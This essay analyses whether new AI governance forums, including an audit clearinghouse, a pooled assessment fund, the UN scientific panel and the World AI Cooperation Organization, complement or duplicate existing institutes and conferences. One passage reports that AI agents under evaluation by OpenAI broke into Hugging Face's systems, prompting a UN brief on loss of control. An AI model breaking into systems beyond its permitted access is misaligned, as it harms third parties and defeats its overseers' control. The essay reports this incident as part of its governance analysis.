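The US and China dominate AI research, and a network with only one of them can't set a standard that both accept. In the multilingual exercise, for example, Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Canada handled the Cantonese ones. Both had the language skills, but no Chinese institute took part, so none could object to the translations or to what counted as an acceptable answer. A Chinese developer could fairly call the results a foreign assessment, even if the testers made no mistakes.

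China's membership would bring its own difficulties. Members share expertise on cyberattacks and other security matters, and some would probably share less if a rival state joined. They might also struggle to agree on what counts as harmful speech. Ten broadly friendly members can do technical work faster, which helps when models change every few months.

People outside the network can still use its methods. Singapore put the multilingual datasets on the public website of Moonshot, its free testing toolkit. A laboratory in Beijing could therefore rerun the Mandarin prompts and publish its objections without any government having to join anything or share secrets.

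Conferences could also be a place to discuss those objections. The network has held meetings alongside NeurIPS and ICML, where Chinese researchers present a large share of the papers. If those researchers move to Chinese conferences, the institutes will lose one of their easiest ways to meet them.

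## Would new neutral forums duplicate or complement these institutions?

The network of government institutes leaves out China, outside evaluators depend on companies for access, and the large conferences are short of reviewers. People have proposed or founded several new forums in response. Four questions help to show whether a forum complements the existing institutions or duplicates them:

- Does it perform a function that no existing body performs?
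- Does it bring in parties who now stay out?
- Does it obtain information that others cannot?
- Does it draw on the same scarce reviewers, evaluators and funds?

A forum that does well on the first three can still do harm on the fourth, because an evaluator who joins it has to leave other work undone, and that work may have been more useful.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will take two person-years if its team of six works full time for four months. One such project a year on each of four subjects, at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, would take 48 person-years. That is 8% of a year's work by the roughly 600 people who worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025. The field could probably staff one such set of audits, though few of the 600 know how to evaluate a frontier model. It would struggle to staff a second set for another body. New forums do less damage if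 they train people, raise money that would not otherwise reach the field, or take over existing work.

### One central body or many overlapping ones

Scholars of international relations have long debated whether one body or several overlapping ones would govern a subject better. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) applies this debate to AI, using the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. The paper is about rules for governments, but most of its arguments also apply to bodies that coordinate research.

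A central body has more power than separate agreements. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Separate agreements can also work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree on a fix.

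A single body is also cheaper to take part in and to staff. A poor country or a small charity can't send people to every meeting, and each extra organisation has to hire its own machine learning experts.

Central bodies take a long time to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Talks also slow down as more countries join. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the 125 parties to a later round needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut.

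If a company or government captures the only body in a field, no other body can do its job, and a public failure could discredit better proposals. With several separate bodies, the work would go undone only if all of them failed at once. But this protection is incomplete, because powerful companies and states can afford to send representatives to every forum and weaker ones can't.

Strict rules also discourage countries from joining, so a body that everyone is willing to join tends to have weak rules. For example, negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the US could join without a vote in the Senate.

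Having several forums lets governments and campaigners choose the one that suits them. Campaigners got a treaty banning landmines by moving to a new forum. Rich countries moved the issue of intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over developing countries' protests. Defenders of overlapping bodies say that such bodies can experiment, learn from each other and merge later. The WTO grew out of many separate trade treaties, though this took decades.

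Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could help, but a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. For now, they recommend monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict each other, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to.

Since then, governments have created two new AI bodies much faster than the history of Kyoto would suggest. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel in August 2025, and the panel published its first report about ten months later. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and had 29 signatures within a year. Neither body has announced binding limits on AI developers, as we would expect from the trade-off between breadth and depth.

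### Venues that researchers have already founded

Researchers have started several new venues since 2018, which provide natural trials of whether a new forum helps.

| Venue | Started | Main audience | Difference from the large conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT (Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) | 2018 | Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists | Concentrates on AI's effects on people and institutions |
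| TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) | 2022 | Machine learning researchers | Reviews papers all year and mainly considers whether the evidence supports the claims |
| SaTML (Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning) | 2023 | Security, privacy and machine learning researchers | Concentrates on attacks, defences and privacy |
| COLM (Conference on Language Modeling) | 2024 | Language-model researchers | Covers one kind of model |
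| IASEAI (International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) | 2025 | Safety and ethics researchers and people in policy | Brings the two research communities together |

None of these venues has visibly relieved the large conferences, whose submissions have kept rising sharply. COLM received about 1,000 papers in its first year. Even if all of them would otherwise have gone to ICLR, they would offset only about an eighth of ICLR's growth between 2025 and 2026. The large conferences might have grown even more without the new venues.

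New venues have not eased the load on old ones, partly because researchers write more papers than they used to. Chen and colleagues found that output per AI faculty member had more than doubled in a decade, to over 4.5 papers a year. A new venue can therefore fill up without taking many papers from the old ones.

Even when authors move a paper to a new venue, it still needs about three reviewers, often from the same pool. A venue can therefore reduce the total work only by reducing the number of times each paper is reviewed. Suppose authors resubmit a paper until it is accepted, with the same chance of acceptance each time. If that chance is 25%, the paper needs 1/0.25 = 4 rounds on average, or 12 reviews. If the chance is 50%, it needs two rounds on average, or six reviews.

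TMLR could save work in this way because it doesn't require a paper to be especially novel or important, so there is less need to submit a sound but modest paper to one conference after another. The 64 TMLR papers in NeurIPS's 2026 programme would have needed about 190 reviews if submitted to the main conference, whose 30,709 submissions required about 92,000. But TMLR introduced quotas for authors in 2026, so it evidently has trouble with the number of submissions too.

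The specialist venues have done more to bring in new people. A lawyer who studies automated hiring has little reason to write a nine-page machine learning paper for NeurIPS, but can present the work at FAccT. But specialist venues also make it easier for neighbouring groups to ignore each other. Few of the safety papers Silva counted appeared at ethics conferences. IASEAI tries to reduce this separation, but it held its first conference only in February 2025, so it is too early to tell whether the two groups now work together more.

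### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose changing how AI companies get their auditors, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They want a US federal clearinghouse with three jobs:

- **Accreditation.** It would set minimum standards for auditing firms, with direct government oversight.
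- **Funding.** Developers who opted in would pay fees, which would support the accredited auditors and make it easier for new firms to enter the market.
- **Assignment.** The clearinghouse would decide which auditor examined which developer.

The third job, assigning auditors, is the most unusual. Public companies in the US choose their own financial auditors from the firms that an independent board accredits. If one of ten accredited AI auditors is lenient, a developer with a free choice can pick that one every time, but would get it only 10% of the time if the clearinghouse assigned auditors at random. The other nine could also be frank without worrying about losing a client.

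Purely random assignment wouldn't work for every audit, because evaluators specialise. An expert on biological weapons may not be able to judge whether a company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving coding agent. For some subjects the clearinghouse might have only two or three qualified teams, and it would have to exclude any with a conflict of interest.

Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to provide neutral technical oversight. They would therefore leave the technical work to private auditors under government supervision. This partly protects individual audits from political pressure, but that pressure could still affect which firms get accreditation. A clearinghouse under US government oversight would also struggle to persuade China that its findings were neutral.

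The clearinghouse proposal came out on 28 September 2026, the day before the White House accord. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor by the end of December, so the first contracts will follow the arrangement the clearinghouse is meant to replace.

### A pooled fund for assessments

A less ambitious reform would change who pays and selects the evaluators without creating a new federal body. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company that spent $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, and one that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million.

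The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, would bring the companies together and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit would run the new fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would check that assessors had relevant experience and good security, then choose and pay one for each assessment. Assessors would have to move to another company after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

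Koivula and Tlaie compare this to the origin of TÜV, the German system of technical inspection. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The comparison is useful but limited, because a boiler owner stood to lose a building, whereas much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people outside the company. A qualified technician could also have found the boiler's fault, while evaluators still disagree about how to test AI systems for potential harm. Koivula and Tlaie recognise the first difference, and want liability laws and insurance discounts to give developers a stronger reason to cooperate.

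If each of the accord's six signatories paid $10–50 million a year, the fund would have $60–300 million a year. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so a fund of this size could greatly reduce evaluators' reliance on donors.

The accord doesn't use a pooled fund, but the companies could start one later. The end of the first auditing contracts would be a convenient time.

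### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to review the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a yearly meeting where governments can discuss it. Fudan University describes the Dialogue as a platform for all 193 member states, companies, academics and social organisations.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). They serve in a personal capacity, and their co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Its main warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to make good policy but may be too late to act once the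 evidence is clear.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, after organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. IISD reports that the city hosted two other international technology meetings that week. This made it cheaper for small delegations to attend all three, easing one problem of fragmented governance. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and the panel will publish its next annual report in time for it.

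The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also publish short briefs between its annual reports. It released the first, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face over the summer. The panel says that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents. It distinguishes what happened from what might happen later, and does not predict a severe loss of control. It also discusses how aviation and medicine manage risks through incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

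A brief published within months of an incident is useful to governments, because few have staff who could analyse the incident themselves. But the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, as Tony Oweke points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and the panel released this one as an unedited advance version.

### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

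The UN panel looks a lot like the International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write with feedback from an advisory panel of government nominees.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 30 countries at the Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Subject | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities and risks in seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety |
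| Experts | More than 100 contributors | 40 members |
| Official audience | International AI summits | The General Assembly and the Global Dialogue |
| Administrative support | UK AI Security Institute | UN bodies |
| Leadership | Yoshua Bengio | Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa |

New forums and existing institutions overlap most in summarising technical evidence about risk. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reviewed this evidence in 220 pages with 1,451 references. Five months later, the UN panel issued much the same warning about safeguards as their review. The panel's warning adds little independent confirmation, because the same person led both groups and they drew on much of the same research.

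The panel adds more when it covers subjects outside the Safety Report's remit, such as AI's economic effects, and when it talks to governments that didn't take part in the AI summits. It can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year, according to a United Nations transcript. This gives it a standing place on the UN's agenda, whereas a summit series depends on a government offering to host the next meeting.

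Bengio's two jobs are a case of institutions competing for the same expert, but they could also make it easier to divide the work. The UN panel could use the Safety Report as its main technical source and spend its time on the other subjects and on urgent briefs. If both groups review the same papers every year, they will waste the time of people who could be doing research or evaluating models.

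### How far the climate comparison goes

People often compare these groups with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Bengio says in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the IPCC inspired the Safety Report. Like the IPCC, both AI groups summarise other people's research so that governments can argue about policy from a shared set of facts. They resemble the IPCC less in several other respects.

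The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete a cycle of reports, and the equivalent body for biodiversity takes about three. On the IPCC's timetable, work on an AI report published in 2026 would have started before ChatGPT existed. Annual reports are a sensible response, but they give reviewers much less time to find mistakes.

Governments also have a smaller role in the UN's AI panel than in the climate and biodiversity bodies, where a plenary of member states sets the rules and governments help choose the questions and approve the summaries. The AI panel has no such plenary. According to Oweke's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write its rules, including those on conflicts of interest, without guidance from its founding resolution. Developing countries had wanted a modest link to governments, but richer countries strongly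 opposed it.

Oweke formerly represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he has a stake in the question. He does recognise that government involvement has made it increasingly difficult to get the IPCC's reports approved.

The biggest difference is access to evidence. A climate scientist can measure the temperature of the ocean without an oil company's permission, but much of the best evidence about advanced AI is inside a few companies. The UN panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, not to inspect those companies. To assess how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, for example, it would have to start with the same redacted version of METR's assessment as everyone else.

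Industry experts can partly fill this gap, but they bring conflicts of interest. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. Excluding them would make the panel more independent but less familiar with the systems it studies.

Finally, the IPCC's work feeds into negotiations under a climate treaty, while the Global Dialogue has no AI treaty to strengthen. The UN's Internet Governance Forum may be a closer comparison. It brings together a similar mix of participants, but Cihon and colleagues point out that it has no mandate to negotiate agreements or even consolidate principles. Such a forum can help people understand each other's positions, but it is unlikely to settle many disputes.

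### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO is an intergovernmental body outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although the UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony.

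WAICO's founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. More countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Togo, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Cao and Sun's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). WAICO was still being set up, so it has no work to judge yet.

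RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from an association of communications authorities in former Soviet countries, lists the main functions of the new organisation (WAICO) as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. China's foreign ministry also emphasises practical help for developing countries. International standards bodies already do some of this work, but many of WAICO's members have had little say in how AI develops, and cheap open models and training could be worth more to them than another declaration of principles.

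None of the founders named above belongs to the network of government testing institutes. WAICO could therefore bring many countries into technical work on AI for the first time. It could also create a second set of standards alongside the network's. A developer in Brazil might then have to test the same model twice, and each group could dismiss the other's results.

The two groups could avoid some of this by exchanging test data and comparing results before they write standards. China and the network's members can all attend the Global Dialogue, so they could arrange the exchange there without either group joining the other's organisation.

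### Verdicts and objections

| Proposal | New function? | New parties? | New information? | Same scarce people and money? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Yes, neutral assignment of auditors | Possibly new auditing firms | Only if developers grant access | Same evaluators, but new fees | Complements, if developers join |
| Pooled assessment fund | Yes, shared payment for assessments | Few | Only if developers grant access | Same evaluators, but new money | Complements |
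| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Partly: a universal forum and quick briefs | Yes, countries outside the AI summits | No special access | Many of the same experts | Complements on participation, partly duplicates on evidence |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Partly: help for developing countries, alongside familiar work on standards | Yes, countries outside the testing network | None announced | Unclear until it hires staff | Complements for its members, but is not neutral |

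The clearinghouse could make audits more independent but less informative. Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, possibly because the company already knew METR's work. A developer might show much less to an auditor it had not chosen. The clearinghouse could require a minimum level of access, but the scheme is voluntary, so developers who disliked the requirement could leave. This objection is serious enough that a trial with one or two willing companies should come before a national system.

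A pooled fund would protect an evaluator who criticised one developer, but not necessarily one who criticised them all. If an evaluator concluded that the whole industry should slow down, every contributor would have a reason to want a different evaluator next time. The fund's managers would also have a lot of power, since an organisation they rejected might have few other sources of income. The fund would be safer as one of several sources of money, so existing donors should not withdraw as soon as it opens.

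The UN panel's broad membership may have little effect on how models are trained if the few governments that host leading developers ignore its findings. But many other countries that buy and regulate AI systems have no government institute to advise them, so the panel can be useful to them even if it has no influence on the US or Chinese governments.

WAICO's supporters could reasonably object that other institutions have national ties too. The UK provides the Safety Report's secretariat, and NeurIPS must comply with US sanctions law. By that standard, China's role as founder and host should not disqualify WAICO from earning the trust of China's rivals. WAICO's decisions will be better evidence of whether it is neutral than its location, especially if its members ever adopt a standard that Chinese developers oppose.
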